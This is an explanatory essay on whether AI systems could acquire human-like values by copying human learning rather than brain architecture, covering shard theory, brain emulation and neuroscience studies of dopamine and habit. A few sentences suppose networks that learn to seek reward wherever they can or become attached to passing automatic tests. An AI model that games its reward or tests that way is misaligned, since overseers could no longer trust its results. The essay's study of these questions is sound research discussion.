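# Whether human-like values come from a similar training process or a similar brain architecture

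## The claim that values come from training rather than architecture

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass signals to one another. It learns by changing the strength of the connections between those units, and in that respect it resembles a brain. These networks now hold conversations and write software, and they regularly receive requests their makers didn't foresee. People face unforeseen situations too, and mostly apply their values to them without instruction. Somebody who learned as a child not to open other people's letters will usually see that the same goes for their e-mail. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would like machines to extend human values in this way. They disagree about whether engineers must copy the human brain itself, or whether it is enough to copy the way the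 brain learns and use any network design.

The best-developed case for copying only the human learning process, and not the brain's architecture, is shard theory. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, set it out in 2022. A shard is a set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and that certain contexts trigger. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and the friend's presence then inclines the person to seek their company. Shard theorists call any such influence a "value", so a fondness for a friend counts as a value just as much as a conviction about justice does.

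### What copying a brain would involve

The most literal way to give a machine human values is to build a working copy of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of whole brain emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. It uses "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs from the same inputs but may compute them differently.

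Their illustration is a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

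This is a thought experiment, not an empirical result, and it concerns one person's private memories. Values that most people share leave traces in the writing of millions, which gives a network much more evidence than a single diary would. Still, some of the logic carries over, because two systems can agree on every sentence in the record and disagree on the first case outside it.

Zanichelli and colleagues list several motives for brain emulation, including the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. Nobody will be able to test that hope soon. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at single-cell, single-spike resolution. The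 cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons need more human proofreading because they are larger and more intricate. Researchers also don't know which biological details a faithful copy has to include, though non-neuronal cells and chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits may be essential.

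An approach that only had to copy the brain's way of learning would avoid nearly all of this, but it would raise the same kind of question about what the copy can leave out.

### The parts of a learning system

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. This division helps clarify what "the way the brain learns" covers.

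A learner's architecture is the fixed structure it has before any learning: its units, how they connect, and what can influence what. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each first-layer unit receives signals from one small patch of the picture. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every earlier word in a text can directly affect how the network processes the current one. Marblestone says the transformer owes little to the brain.

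The objective is the quantity that training pushes the learner to improve, and training signals measure how well the learner is doing on it. For a network that names birds in photographs, the objective might be the probability it assigns to the correct species. A learning rule then changes the network's connections to reduce the error, or shortfall on the objective. The usual rule, gradient descent, calculates how fast the error would rise if a connection grew slightly stronger, then moves the connection's strength a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50. If the error rises by 2 for each unit of added strength and the step size is 0.01, the new strength is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.48. Training repeatedly adjusts every connection in the network this way.

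Most of the argument about values concerns two kinds of training. In self-supervised prediction, the correct answers come from the data itself. The network receives the words "she put the kettle on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The learning rule then raises the probability of "stove" because that was the next word in the sentence. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts without being given the right answer, and the learning rule makes whatever it did before a reward more likely in similar circumstances. For example, a program that is new to a tennis-like video game moves its paddle more or less at random. When a movement happens to win a point, the program becomes more likely to repeat it the next time the ball comes in at that angle.

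The training process is everything that changes a learner's connections: the learning rule, the objective, the experience, and the order of that experience. A learning history is narrower because it belongs to one learner. Two sisters have brains of nearly the same design and may have grown up in the same house, but their histories of experience and reward differ from the first day.

Anyone who claims that values come from training rather than architecture also has to explain generalization, which is how a learner behaves in situations its training did not cover. Suppose two networks learn to recognize cows from photographs of cows in pastures, and both get perfect scores, but one responds to the shape of the animal and the other mostly to the grass. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal this difference, which their scores could not. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for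 sharing toys with her brother may become generous, eager for praise, or generous only when a parent is in the room, and at home these can look identical. Which of these lessons a learner picks up may depend on its architecture as well as its experience.

Genes build innate reward circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that produce the brain's own reward signals. These circuits are part of the brain's fixed structure, but they also supply part of its objective, so people who argue that values come from training count them as part of training. Anyone who proposes to copy human learning therefore has to copy these signals or find a substitute for them.

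### Pope's case for copying the process

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast with researchers who work on the dangers of AI, Pope gave two reasons for studying how human values form. The modest reason is that people who want AI to respect human values should know what those values are and how they arise. The bolder reason is that, in his view, the best way to align an AI is to have it form its values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process that forms them in people.

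Pope worried about what he called the "unknown unknown" aspects of human values. Nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so a designer who works from a list will leave something out, and a single omission could be ruinous. Pope mentioned an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mind with every human value except boredom might find one best experience and repeat it forever. People don't even think to list much of what they care about. In another of Pope's examples, someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters bringing her out. It doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also get her out, so they wouldn't think to forbid it.

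Pope argued that repeating the process that produced a thing gives a better chance of reproducing features that nobody knew to aim at. Suppose someone wants the best possible replica of a classical painting. They could print a photograph of it, or ask a painter to look at it and paint another. The print will be closer to the original in everything the camera records. But if the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint later turns out to be what mattered, only the painter's version will have reproduced some of it, even though no one asked for it.

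Filan objected that a good camera is much easier to get than the ability to paint well, and that it gives fine control over every detail it can register. Similarly, an engineer who specified the measurable parts of human values from the top down might capture those parts far more accurately.

Pope replied that the analogy fails here because AI has no equivalent of the camera. Deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers, corresponds to painting and is the only approach that works. The camera would correspond to an explicit procedure that searches for the best action and that theorists design from first principles, but such a procedure barely exists.

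That answers only part of Filan's objection. Pope was comparing deep learning with methods outside it, but an engineer can face the same choice within deep learning, between giving the network something like a human history and specifying measurable targets to train toward directly. Pope himself said that engineers can usually obtain whatever they can express in an objective, given enough scale and training, and a network built that way is effectively a camera. His case then rests on the features of human values that no one has managed to measure, and its strength depends on how much of what matters is among those features.

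Filan also suggested a different plan, which was to keep people in the loop and find a method that pulls an AI toward whatever they turn out to want. The people would still have all their desires, so the designer would be less likely to forget one. Pope doubted that any such all-purpose method exists. He saw goals as by-products of how a network happened to learn, and pointed out that although OpenAI trained GPT-4 to reduce its error in predicting text, GPT-4 does not have the goal of reducing that error. He was only moderately confident in this view. If he is right, it makes some sense to fall back on the one process that has a record of producing human values.

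The painting comparison has a further gap that concerns architecture. The painter's copy smells like the original because both are made of oil and pigment. A robot arm that repeated every stroke in acrylic would reproduce the texture but not the smell. Repeating a process reproduces an unforeseen feature only if the repetition includes whatever caused that feature, which may be the materials as much as the method. If the brain's wiring is one of the materials of human values, Pope's reasoning supports brain emulation. More premises are needed to conclude that copying the learning process is enough and the wiring can be ignored.

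### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human values form within a lifetime, by the reinforcement of context-bound heuristics, that is, rules of thumb that operate in circumstances like those in which they earned a reward.
2. What the genome adds is simple enough for engineers to reproduce or replace.
3. Artificial networks that learn by reinforcement form values in the same way.
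4. The training of AI systems is similar to human learning in the respects that matter, or engineers can make it so.
5. Learners with similar histories generalize alike even when their architectures differ.

If these claims are true, a network with the right training could acquire human-like values and extend them to new cases as people do, whatever its architecture.

Premises 1 and 2 are about people. If genes specified values directly, copying human learning would not reproduce them. On AXRP, Pope accepted Filan's summary that the genome sets up a learning process rather than specifying beliefs or preferences, with exceptions such as reflexes. The word "simple" in premise 2 also matters, because a reward for the taste of sugar is easy to describe and to replace with something else, while a thousand finely adjusted social rewards, if people are born with them, would be harder to describe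 or replace.

Either of premises 3 and 4 could hold without the other. A network might form context-bound values exactly as a child does, but without a human upbringing. If its experience consisted of writing programs that must pass automatic tests, it might end up with an attachment to passing tests that has no human counterpart. Another network might receive a faithful copy of a human upbringing but, because its learning mechanism differs from ours, learn to seek reward wherever it can get it. Pope believes that the training of present language models already comes close to human learning, which would make premise 4 largely true today.

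Premise 5 extends the argument from cases that training covered to cases it did not, which are the ones the original question was about. Shard theorists have sometimes made the claim about specific architectures, saying that a large enough transformer and a large enough convolutional network, trained on the same data in the same order, should arrive at broadly similar values. Many machine-learning researchers would dispute this because they think networks need particular built-in structure to learn as people do.

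Premise 5 is plausible only with a qualification. Architecture affects what a learner can do, and therefore what it experiences. A network that cannot learn to read will never have the experiences that reading brings, and is unlikely to value books. A defender of the premise can accept this and maintain that architecture affects values only by affecting experience. On this view, deafness shapes a person's values in the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain. But Pope conceded more when he told Filan that the distances between brain regions influence which computations the brain can easily represent, and that the level of noise in neurons probably influences how people generalize. Both would be ways that the brain's physical design affects values besides changing what a person can experience.

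### A strong and a weak version

People who say that values come from training may mean either of two things. The strong version is that similar training is enough, so any sufficiently capable network that learns as people learn will come to value what people value, and will carry those values into new situations as people do. This version requires all five premises to hold with few exceptions. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. The premises are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how moderate doubts add up.

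The weak version of the claim is that changing a learner's training, meaning what it experiences and is rewarded for, will usually alter its values more than changing its architecture. It depends on a loose form of premise 1, that people's values come mostly from learning, and a comparative form of premise 5, that learners with similar histories and different architectures generalize more alike than learners with the same architecture and different histories. It can be true even if the other premises are false. If innate rewards are too intricate for engineers to reproduce, they are still training signals. If networks turn out to seek reward instead of forming context-bound values, their training will have made them do so. The weak version also doesn't require AI training to resemble a human childhood.

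Marblestone stresses training but doubts that the genome's part in it is simple. He argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, which fits the weak version. But he also thinks, following the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, that the brain's training signals are far more diverse and elaborate than those engineers now use. If he is right, premise 2 is doubtful, and so is the strong version.

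The weak version has its own difficulty, because whether training matters more than architecture depends on how much each varies. Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, with similar architectures, so training is bound to account for most of the differences in their behavior. A human brain differs from a transformer far more than transformers differ from each other, so comparing transformers reveals little about the effects of that larger difference. An engineer who accepted only the weak version would have good reason to work on rewards and experience before redesigning the network, but no assurance that the resulting values would be human.

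## How shard theory says human values form

According to Premise 1, people's values form within a lifetime, as rewards strengthen rules of thumb tied to particular contexts. In a 2022 essay, Pope and Turner proposed a mechanism for this, tracing development from a newborn with little more than reflexes to an adult who would wade into a pond to save a stranger's child. Neuroscientists and psychologists have published a good deal about reward and habit since then, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the theory.

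### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of our perceiving and planning, is wired randomly at the local level at birth. They think genes determine where its regions lie and roughly which regions connect, but the fine connections within a region hold no useful information until experience changes them. Pope softened this a little on AXRP, where he said the genome specifies the structure of the cortex at birth, but the specification contains very little information about behavior.

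Shard theorists also assume that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts what it is about to see, hear or think, and each wrong prediction adjusts its connections. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of your vision before you turn to look. Over time, this learning gives a child a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what.

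Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with reward signals from innate circuits. When sugar touches the tongue, these circuits fire, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before. The circuits respond to simple things like tastes, and shard theorists argue that genes could not have wired them to detect a learned concept such as honesty. Credit assignment, which determines what a reward strengthens, would also have to be crude. Udell suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that became active in the 30 seconds before the reward.

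Reward plays a smaller part than prediction in this account. Pope told Filan that most of our thinking comes from prediction, and that a little reinforcement steers it in useful directions.

### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. At first he moves more or less at random, until his hand closes on a juice pouch and the pouch ends up in his mouth. The sugar activates his reward circuits, and credit assignment strengthens the cortical activity from the moments before, including the activity that closed his hand when a pouch was in view. It also strengthens some irrelevant activity, such as the activity that kicked his left leg. Later rewards keep strengthening the grabbing, because it repeatedly leads to juice, but not the kicking, which does so only by accident. The baby soon has a dependable rule of grabbing a pouch whenever one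 is in front of him.

When the pouch is out of reach, grabbing fails. Sometimes the baby turns or crawls and the pouch comes within reach. The grabbing rule then takes over, and he gets his drink. The reward strengthens the crawling along with the grabbing. It can strengthen crying in the same way, if crying makes an adult bring the pouch closer.

Meanwhile, the baby has learned through prediction that pouches still exist when he can't see them, and that they tend to be in the kitchen. Now his thoughts can lead to rewards too. If he happens to picture the pouch in the kitchen, crawls there and drinks, the reward strengthens his habit of picturing where juice might be. He has begun to plan when he imagines the kitchen, expects to find juice there and sets off.

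The juice shard is the whole collection of grabbing, crawling, remembering and planning that juice rewards have built up. Shard theorists say metaphorically that a shard "bids" for plans, meaning that when the baby considers a plan he expects to end in juice, the shard makes him more likely to carry it out. If his grandmother is in the next room, the influences that past cuddles built up will make him more likely to go to her instead. What he does depends on how strongly the scene in front of him triggers each set of influences.

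Pope added on AXRP that values influence both which plans occur to a person and how the person ranks them. He illustrated the influence on which plans occur with an imaginary experiment in which biologists punish groups of beetles for breeding too fast. People asked what will evolve tend to imagine beetles that restrain their own breeding, which is a poor prediction but the sort of solution a decent person thinks of first.

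### Why the baby comes to value juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that reinforcement makes the baby want juice itself, rather than want reward and see juice only as a way to get it. When the reward arrived, he was seeing a pouch, reaching for it and tasting something sweet. He had no thoughts about reward because he had no concept of a reward circuit, so credit assignment strengthened his thoughts about juice.

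Years later he may learn that sugar triggers a signal in his brainstem, but by then he already judges plans by his preferences about things like juice and friends. Suppose a surgeon offers him an electrode that would produce the signal all day. He can foresee that he'd lie in bed and never see his friends again, and none of his shards would lead him to accept that, however large the reward.

Udell uses heroin to make the same point. Most people know that heroin would activate their reward circuits more than anything else, but they avoid it because they foresee that using it would make them neglect everything they now care about. In a milder example, a student turns down the best law school that accepted her because she dislikes her egotism and thinks the school would strengthen it. Her other values can still outweigh her egotism, so she avoids the rewards that would reinforce it. For large,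 sophisticated shards like these, Udell extends the metaphor of bidding to negotiation.

Shard theory can explain a well-known finding that seems to count against it. In the 1950s, researchers found that rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain would press a lever to switch it on until they were exhausted, ignoring food even when they were starving. These rats had already felt the stimulation, and every press strengthened their tendency to press again, so shard theory also implies that they would become fixated on the lever. The two views make different predictions only about a reward that a creature knows about but has never had. The heroin example is a weaker test of that than it looks, because a person who cared only about reward over a whole lifetime might also refuse heroin to avoid the misery that addiction brings later. A painless electrode that worked forever would be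 a cleaner test, but nobody has run it on people. Experiments on artificial networks, described in a later section, can get closer.

### One rewarded rescue in numbers

The same mechanism is supposed to explain moral values, including why people help a child in front of them much more readily than a child far away. A small calculation shows how a single reward could produce this pattern.

Suppose that whether a woman helps depends on two features of her situation: whether there is a child in need, and whether she can see the child's face. Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A child drowning in front of her is then x = (1, 1), and a child in need somewhere out of sight is x = (1, 0). Each feature also has a weight, which stands for the strength of a connection in her brain, and w is the pair of weights. To find the probability p that she helps, multiply each feature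 by its weight and add the results, which gives w·x. The logistic function then turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

At the start, w = (0, 0), so p is 0.50 whatever the situation. When she helps and a reward follows, the weights change according to this rule:

w ← w + αR(1 − p)x

R is the size of the reward and α is the learning rate, and both are 1 in this example. The factor (1 − p) makes the change small if she would almost certainly have helped anyway. The x at the end handles credit assignment, because an absent feature has a value of 0 and so its weight doesn't change.

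Now she pulls a child out of a pond, face to face, and finds the child's relief and the parents' thanks rewarding. Her new weights are (0, 0) + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) × (1, 1), or (0.5, 0.5). The next time she is face to face with a child in need, w·x is 1 and the probability that she helps is 0.73. For a child she can't see, w·x is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The rescue has made her more likely to help in both cases, but the increase is smaller for the child she can't see because that case is less like the rescue.

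A second face-to-face rescue would raise the two figures to 0.82 and 0.68, which widens the gap. If the rescues continued, though, both figures would approach 1 and the gap would eventually close. Adults' concern for distant children does not seem to catch up in this way, so the account needs another factor. Presumably other habits, such as holding on to one's money, discourage helping, and the sight of a face is enough to overcome them while a letter from a charity is not.

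### Could these explanations have failed?

Pope and Turner call results like this retrodictions, meaning that the theory implies something people already knew. They apply the theory to the philosopher Peter Singer's example of the drowning child. Nearly everyone says they would ruin their clothes to save a child from a shallow pond, yet few people regularly give about the price of those clothes to save a child abroad. According to shard theory, this is because most of us learned to help when we could see the person who needed it.

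They explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the same way. Milgram, a psychologist at Yale in the 1960s, had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a man in another room, while an experimenter urged them on. About 65 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the man sat in the same room, 40 percent did, and when the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth did. If people learned to obey authorities who were standing over them, and learned not to hurt people whose pain they could see, obedience should fall in both cases.

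Shard theory can explain all of this, but it may do so too easily, because explaining real findings is weaker evidence for a theory that can also explain made-up ones. Pope and Turner raise this problem themselves with an invented finding, that people reliably become more timid when tall sunflowers surround them. A shard theorist could easily explain this by pointing out that small children spend their days among people who tower over them and praise them for doing as they're told, so tall shapes on every side might bring back the old compliance.

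Shard theory does not specify which features a brain will use, so someone who already knows the answer can usually choose features that produce it. The worked example used "child in need" and "face visible". If "child in need" had been the only feature, one rescue would have raised helping equally for near and distant children. Adding a feature for being surrounded by tall things is enough to produce the sunflower effect. A stricter shard theorist could reject the sunflower claim, because most people have hardly ever stood in a field of sunflowers, and they have walked among plenty of tall trees without being rewarded for meekness.

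Singer's and Milgram's results also have other explanations. Our ancestors lived in small groups and rarely had the chance to help anyone they couldn't see, so natural selection might have favored concern for those nearby. It's also harder to be sure that money sent abroad will do any good. Testing shard theory against these explanations would require comparing people with different learning histories. Shard theory predicts that if a girl's parents praised her for giving to children she knew only from letters, her concern for others as an adult should decrease less with distance. If concern decreased equally with distance whatever a person's upbringing, that would be strong evidence against premise 1.

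Udell also admits that shard theory fails to explain why people get better at recognizing their past mistakes as they grow older and wiser. They may learn from a mistake years afterward, with no punishment to prompt them. But according to shard theory, credit assignment is done by primitive circuits that have no access to an adult's understanding. Udell tentatively suggests that shards influence what a person dwells on, and therefore what the brain's predictive learning can draw on. He calls this account underexplained and says that such puzzles might falsify the theory.

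### What a burst of dopamine strengthens

Animal experiments allow a more direct test, because researchers can deliver the reward signal themselves and watch what it changes. Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release when an animal gets an unexpected reward. In the standard account, the amount released tracks the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that stimulating these neurons right after an action can make an animal repeat it, and that silencing them can stop a natural reward from having that effect.

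Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied how the brain works out which action led to a reward. They fitted mice with wireless motion sensors and let them wander around an open box, while software sorted each mouse's spontaneous movements into about 35 types. They picked one type as each mouse's target. Whenever one of 15 mice made its target movement, light pulses triggered a burst of dopamine similar in size to the one sugar produces. Ten control mice received the light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it.

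The target movement became more frequent after only 10 to 15 bursts. Early on, similar movements also became more frequent, as did movements the mouse had happened to make in the few seconds beforehand, while very different movements became rarer. Over three days of sessions, the mice gradually narrowed their behavior to the target. When the researchers rewarded a different movement instead, the same pattern followed, and the old target fell back to its original frequency.

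This is good evidence for the part of shard theory that concerns credit assignment. The early reward spread to whatever was similar or recent, much as Udell had guessed and much as the reward for the rescue spread to the unseen child. The mice later stopped making the similar movements because those movements kept failing to produce dopamine, and a person's concern for strangers might fade in the same way if helping them brought no reward. But turning the head is much simpler than holding a value. The old target also quickly returned to its original frequency, which raises the question of how anything learned this way could last for decades, as when people remain loyal to friends who haven't rewarded them in years.

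Dopamine also signals prediction errors that don't involve reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release while rats learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue followed another. The release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues and, when the rats later received rewards, their errors in predicting those. Pope and Turner's account requires the brain to learn by both prediction and reward, and this is evidence that it does. It also suggests that the two kinds of learning share mechanisms, which makes it harder to say that reward directs our thoughts and prediction only supplies the knowledge.

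### Habits that form without reward

A second sort of dopamine signal may help explain how learned behavior persists. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to listen to a short burst of tones and then go left or right for a drink, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. They studied the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a deep brain structure that helps select actions. In some mice, they destroyed the dopamine supply to this region. These mice then learned the task more slowly than control mice and never got as good at it.

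The dopamine there rose when a mouse moved toward the opposite side of its body. It had little to do with reward, and a larger or smaller drink than expected made no significant difference. The response shrank as the mice came to make the same move after the same sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. They call the signal "value-free", but by "value" they mean expected reward, which is narrower than what shard theorists mean by the word.

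To test whether the signal causes learning, they triggered it artificially while mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice when they heard the same type of sound again. The same stimulation at the moment of reward had no effect, and the mice didn't seek out places where they received it. So the signal appears to strengthen the association between a sound and an action, such as going left, without making the action feel good.

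In the researchers' computer model, a system that only repeated its past choices performed at chance, because repetition alone can't discover the right answer. A reward-driven system could learn the task alone, but the two together learned faster. Reward first led the model to choose correctly more often than not, and then repetition took over and made that choice persist. The mice showed a similar shift. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum hardly affected their choices early in training, but began to disrupt them consistently once a mouse was getting more than about 65 percent right. In primates, associations in the equivalent region last more than 100 days without any reward.

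These findings partly support shard theory. They describe rules of thumb that are tied to a context, grew out of past rewards, and continue after the rewards stop, which would help explain the loyal friend. They also support the claim that a creature trained by reward need not seek reward. But a mouse acting out of habit isn't seeking the drink either, since such habits tend to persist even when the animal no longer wants what they lead to. The juice shard is supposed to look ahead and favor plans that lead to juice, which a habit that doesn't depend on its results cannot do. The findings therefore fit the baby's grabbing much better than his planning.

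Collins (2025) raises a sharper doubt in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, a reanalysis of seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the experiments, participants saw a series of pictures and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each one. Rounds had between two and six pictures, and larger sets were harder to keep in mind. Psychologists had usually assumed that when there are too many pictures to remember, a slower process of reinforcement learning takes over, raising the value of keys that were right and lowering the value of keys that were wrong.

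If that were so, a person who had pressed the same wrong key twice for a picture should have become less likely to press it again. With few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six, they made an old mistake about as often as a new one in four of the five data sets that went that high, and in two data sets the errors late in learning tended to be repeats. The model that fitted best combined a quick but forgetful working memory, which takes mistakes into account, with a slow process that strengthens whatever key the person pressed, right or wrong. It included no standard reinforcement learning. Neither part could learn the task alone, but together they could, because working memory steers people toward the right key often enough for the slow process to pick up the right habit. The same model also fitted best in a version of the task where feedback was sometimes misleading,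 although only 34 people took part.

Other recent work gives some support to this view. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examined a game in which people repeatedly chose among four options for points. In its simplified model, the latest reward from an option replaced the old estimate of that option's worth, as it would if the person were just remembering the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead adjust the estimate a little after each result.

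None of this refutes premise 1. Participants in these studies pressed keys to be told "correct" or to collect points, which may hardly engage the circuits that respond to sugar or a smile. Pope and Turner's argument also doesn't depend on any particular learning rule, and in Collins's account reward still shapes the eventual habit, though in a different way. But if people acquire habits by repeating what they have consciously kept track of and chosen, then thought influences credit assignment from the beginning, and the primitive circuits have less control over what a person comes to value than Pope and Turner suppose.

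### Praise and punishment as messages

Most rewards meant to teach children values come from other people, who want the child to understand something. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people use rewards to reinforce behavior or to send messages about it. Usually it's impossible to tell, since giving a biscuit for sitting would serve either purpose. So they looked for a case where the two purposes call for different rewards.

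In one experiment, people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping in a flower garden. A teacher who uses rewards to signal "yes, that's right" will reward every step along the path. But a dog that only wants biscuits can exploit this by repeatedly walking forward for a biscuit and going back, without ever entering the house. A teacher who expected the dog to chase rewards would make sure that going around in circles gained the dog nothing.

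In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by different dogs on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), and 36 of them gave ratings that a dog could exploit in this way. One loop up the path and back through the garden earned a dog 1.20 on average. In a different experiment, with a dog that steadily improved, people reduced their rewards for the early steps until that loop no longer gave a net reward, but they didn't stop rewarding those steps altogether.

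The researchers then let people train learners that responded to them, in three experiments with 180 participants each. Some learners tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others tried to work out what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the learners that inferred the teacher's wishes reliably finished the task. When the others went around in circles, people kept rewarding them for it. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy and the rewards were praise.

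These experiments studied how people teach, and the pupils weren't real. Still, if parents teach this way and their children mostly learn what was intended, the children are probably not just trying to get praise. There is also some evidence about how people interpret punishment. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one if it gets the message across. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes research in which people watched an authority in an imaginary society punish someone. What they concluded about the punished act depended on what they already thought of the act and the authority.

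In the simplest version of shard theory, a reward strengthens whatever was active when it came. A problem for this version is that the same reward for the same act can teach children different things. Suppose two mothers each praise their son for admitting that he broke a window. One boy concludes that honesty matters, and the other that his mother is in a good mood. A shard theorist can answer that the boys had different thoughts at the time, so the reward strengthened different thoughts. That seems fair, but it means that nobody can tell what a reward will teach without knowing how the child understands it.

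### Values that nobody rewarded

A broader objection is that reinforcement is only one of the ways people learn. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about memory, attention and emotion. It accepts that past rewards influence us in the way shard theorists describe. In one study it cites, people searched for colored circles, and the colors that had earned them money later caught their attention automatically. The effect was stronger in people whose brains released more dopamine.

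But people also direct their attention according to their goals. Someone may see a carton of juice in the office refrigerator, feel drawn to it, and then remember that it belongs to a coworker who would be upset. Shard theorists can describe this as one shard outbidding another, and conscious plans often do lose to impulses, as when people break their diets. The critique's more serious point is that most of the ideas behind an adult's long-term plans probably come from what others have said or done, not from the adult's own rewards. Babies start to imitate other people very early. A woman may refuse to buy clothes made by child labor although she has never met a child laborer and nobody has ever praised her for refusing.

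*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that acknowledges shard theory as an inspiration, proposes that human values are mainly concepts people pick up from language by unsupervised learning, that is, without anyone marking their answers right or wrong. On this account, reinforcement later helps attach the concepts to behavior. The essay describes itself as speculative, but its account explains the woman and the clothes more easily than the juice example does. She learned from books and conversation what exploitation is, and that people disapprove of it, before the concept began to affect what she bought.

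Shard theorists could accept much of this, given Pope's view that most learning comes from prediction and only a little from reward. But they would have to revise premise 1, which says that reinforcement forms values. The evidence from mice and from learning experiments supports the looser claim that people acquire many of their values during their lives, often in forms tied to particular contexts, and that reward is one influence among several. The weak version of the claim about training requires only this looser premise. An engineer who hopes to copy the process would have more to reproduce, because a child's training would include the people who explain things to her and the examples they set, as well as the rewards.

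## What the genome contributes through innate reward circuits

Some of the rewards that a child learns from come from parents and teachers, and the rest come from her own brain, which makes sugar taste good, pain feel bad and, perhaps, other people's happiness pleasant to see. Genes build the circuits responsible. Premise 2 is that these circuits are simple enough for engineers to reproduce or replace, and shard theorists support this premise with an argument about what genes could wire into a brain.

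### Why genes cannot point to a learned idea

Turner set out the argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose natural selection favored people who feared death. The most direct way to produce them would be a circuit that triggers fear whenever a person thinks about death. To build it, genes would have to connect the fear response to the neurons that represent death. But children acquire the idea of death only years after birth, perhaps when a pet or a grandparent dies, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one person to the next. Genes would have to lay down the wiring before it was determined which neurons those would be.

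Turner compares this to an engineer's situation when she wants an AI to value trees. The network will probably learn a concept of a tree. But before training starts, nobody can write a program that will find the concept among the network's connections and count the trees it represents.

By the same reasoning, Turner infers that genes cannot wire in a detector for thoughts about many of the things people care about, such as their family, cheating on a partner, or who has higher status. Genes can wire in detectors for things that reach the senses in a predictable form. For example, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so an innate circuit could respond to the rough pattern of a cute face and trigger a reward.

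A genetically specified circuit might still locate a learned idea if the idea always formed in the same place. Vision develops in stages, from edges to shapes to whole objects, so perhaps the idea of a person forms in about the same part of everyone's cortex. Turner replies that the cortex of someone blind from birth is organized very differently. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss the idea of a person there, yet blind people care about others. Turner's personal estimate of the chance that evolution had found some workaround began below 4 percent, rose to 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later fell to 3 percent. The last change came partly from reading about old research on chicks, whose supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg. Turner adds that engineers might be able to use such a workaround too, unless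 it depended on advantages that only evolution has.

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the argument would also rule out genes building hearts and retinas, which they do without access to a finished one. He suggested that they might build a fear of death in the same way. But hearts take much the same form in everyone, whereas a person's idea of death depends on what she has seen and heard. Babies can blink from birth but do not fear death in the abstract. If people reliably come to fear it, genes must bring this about partly through learning.

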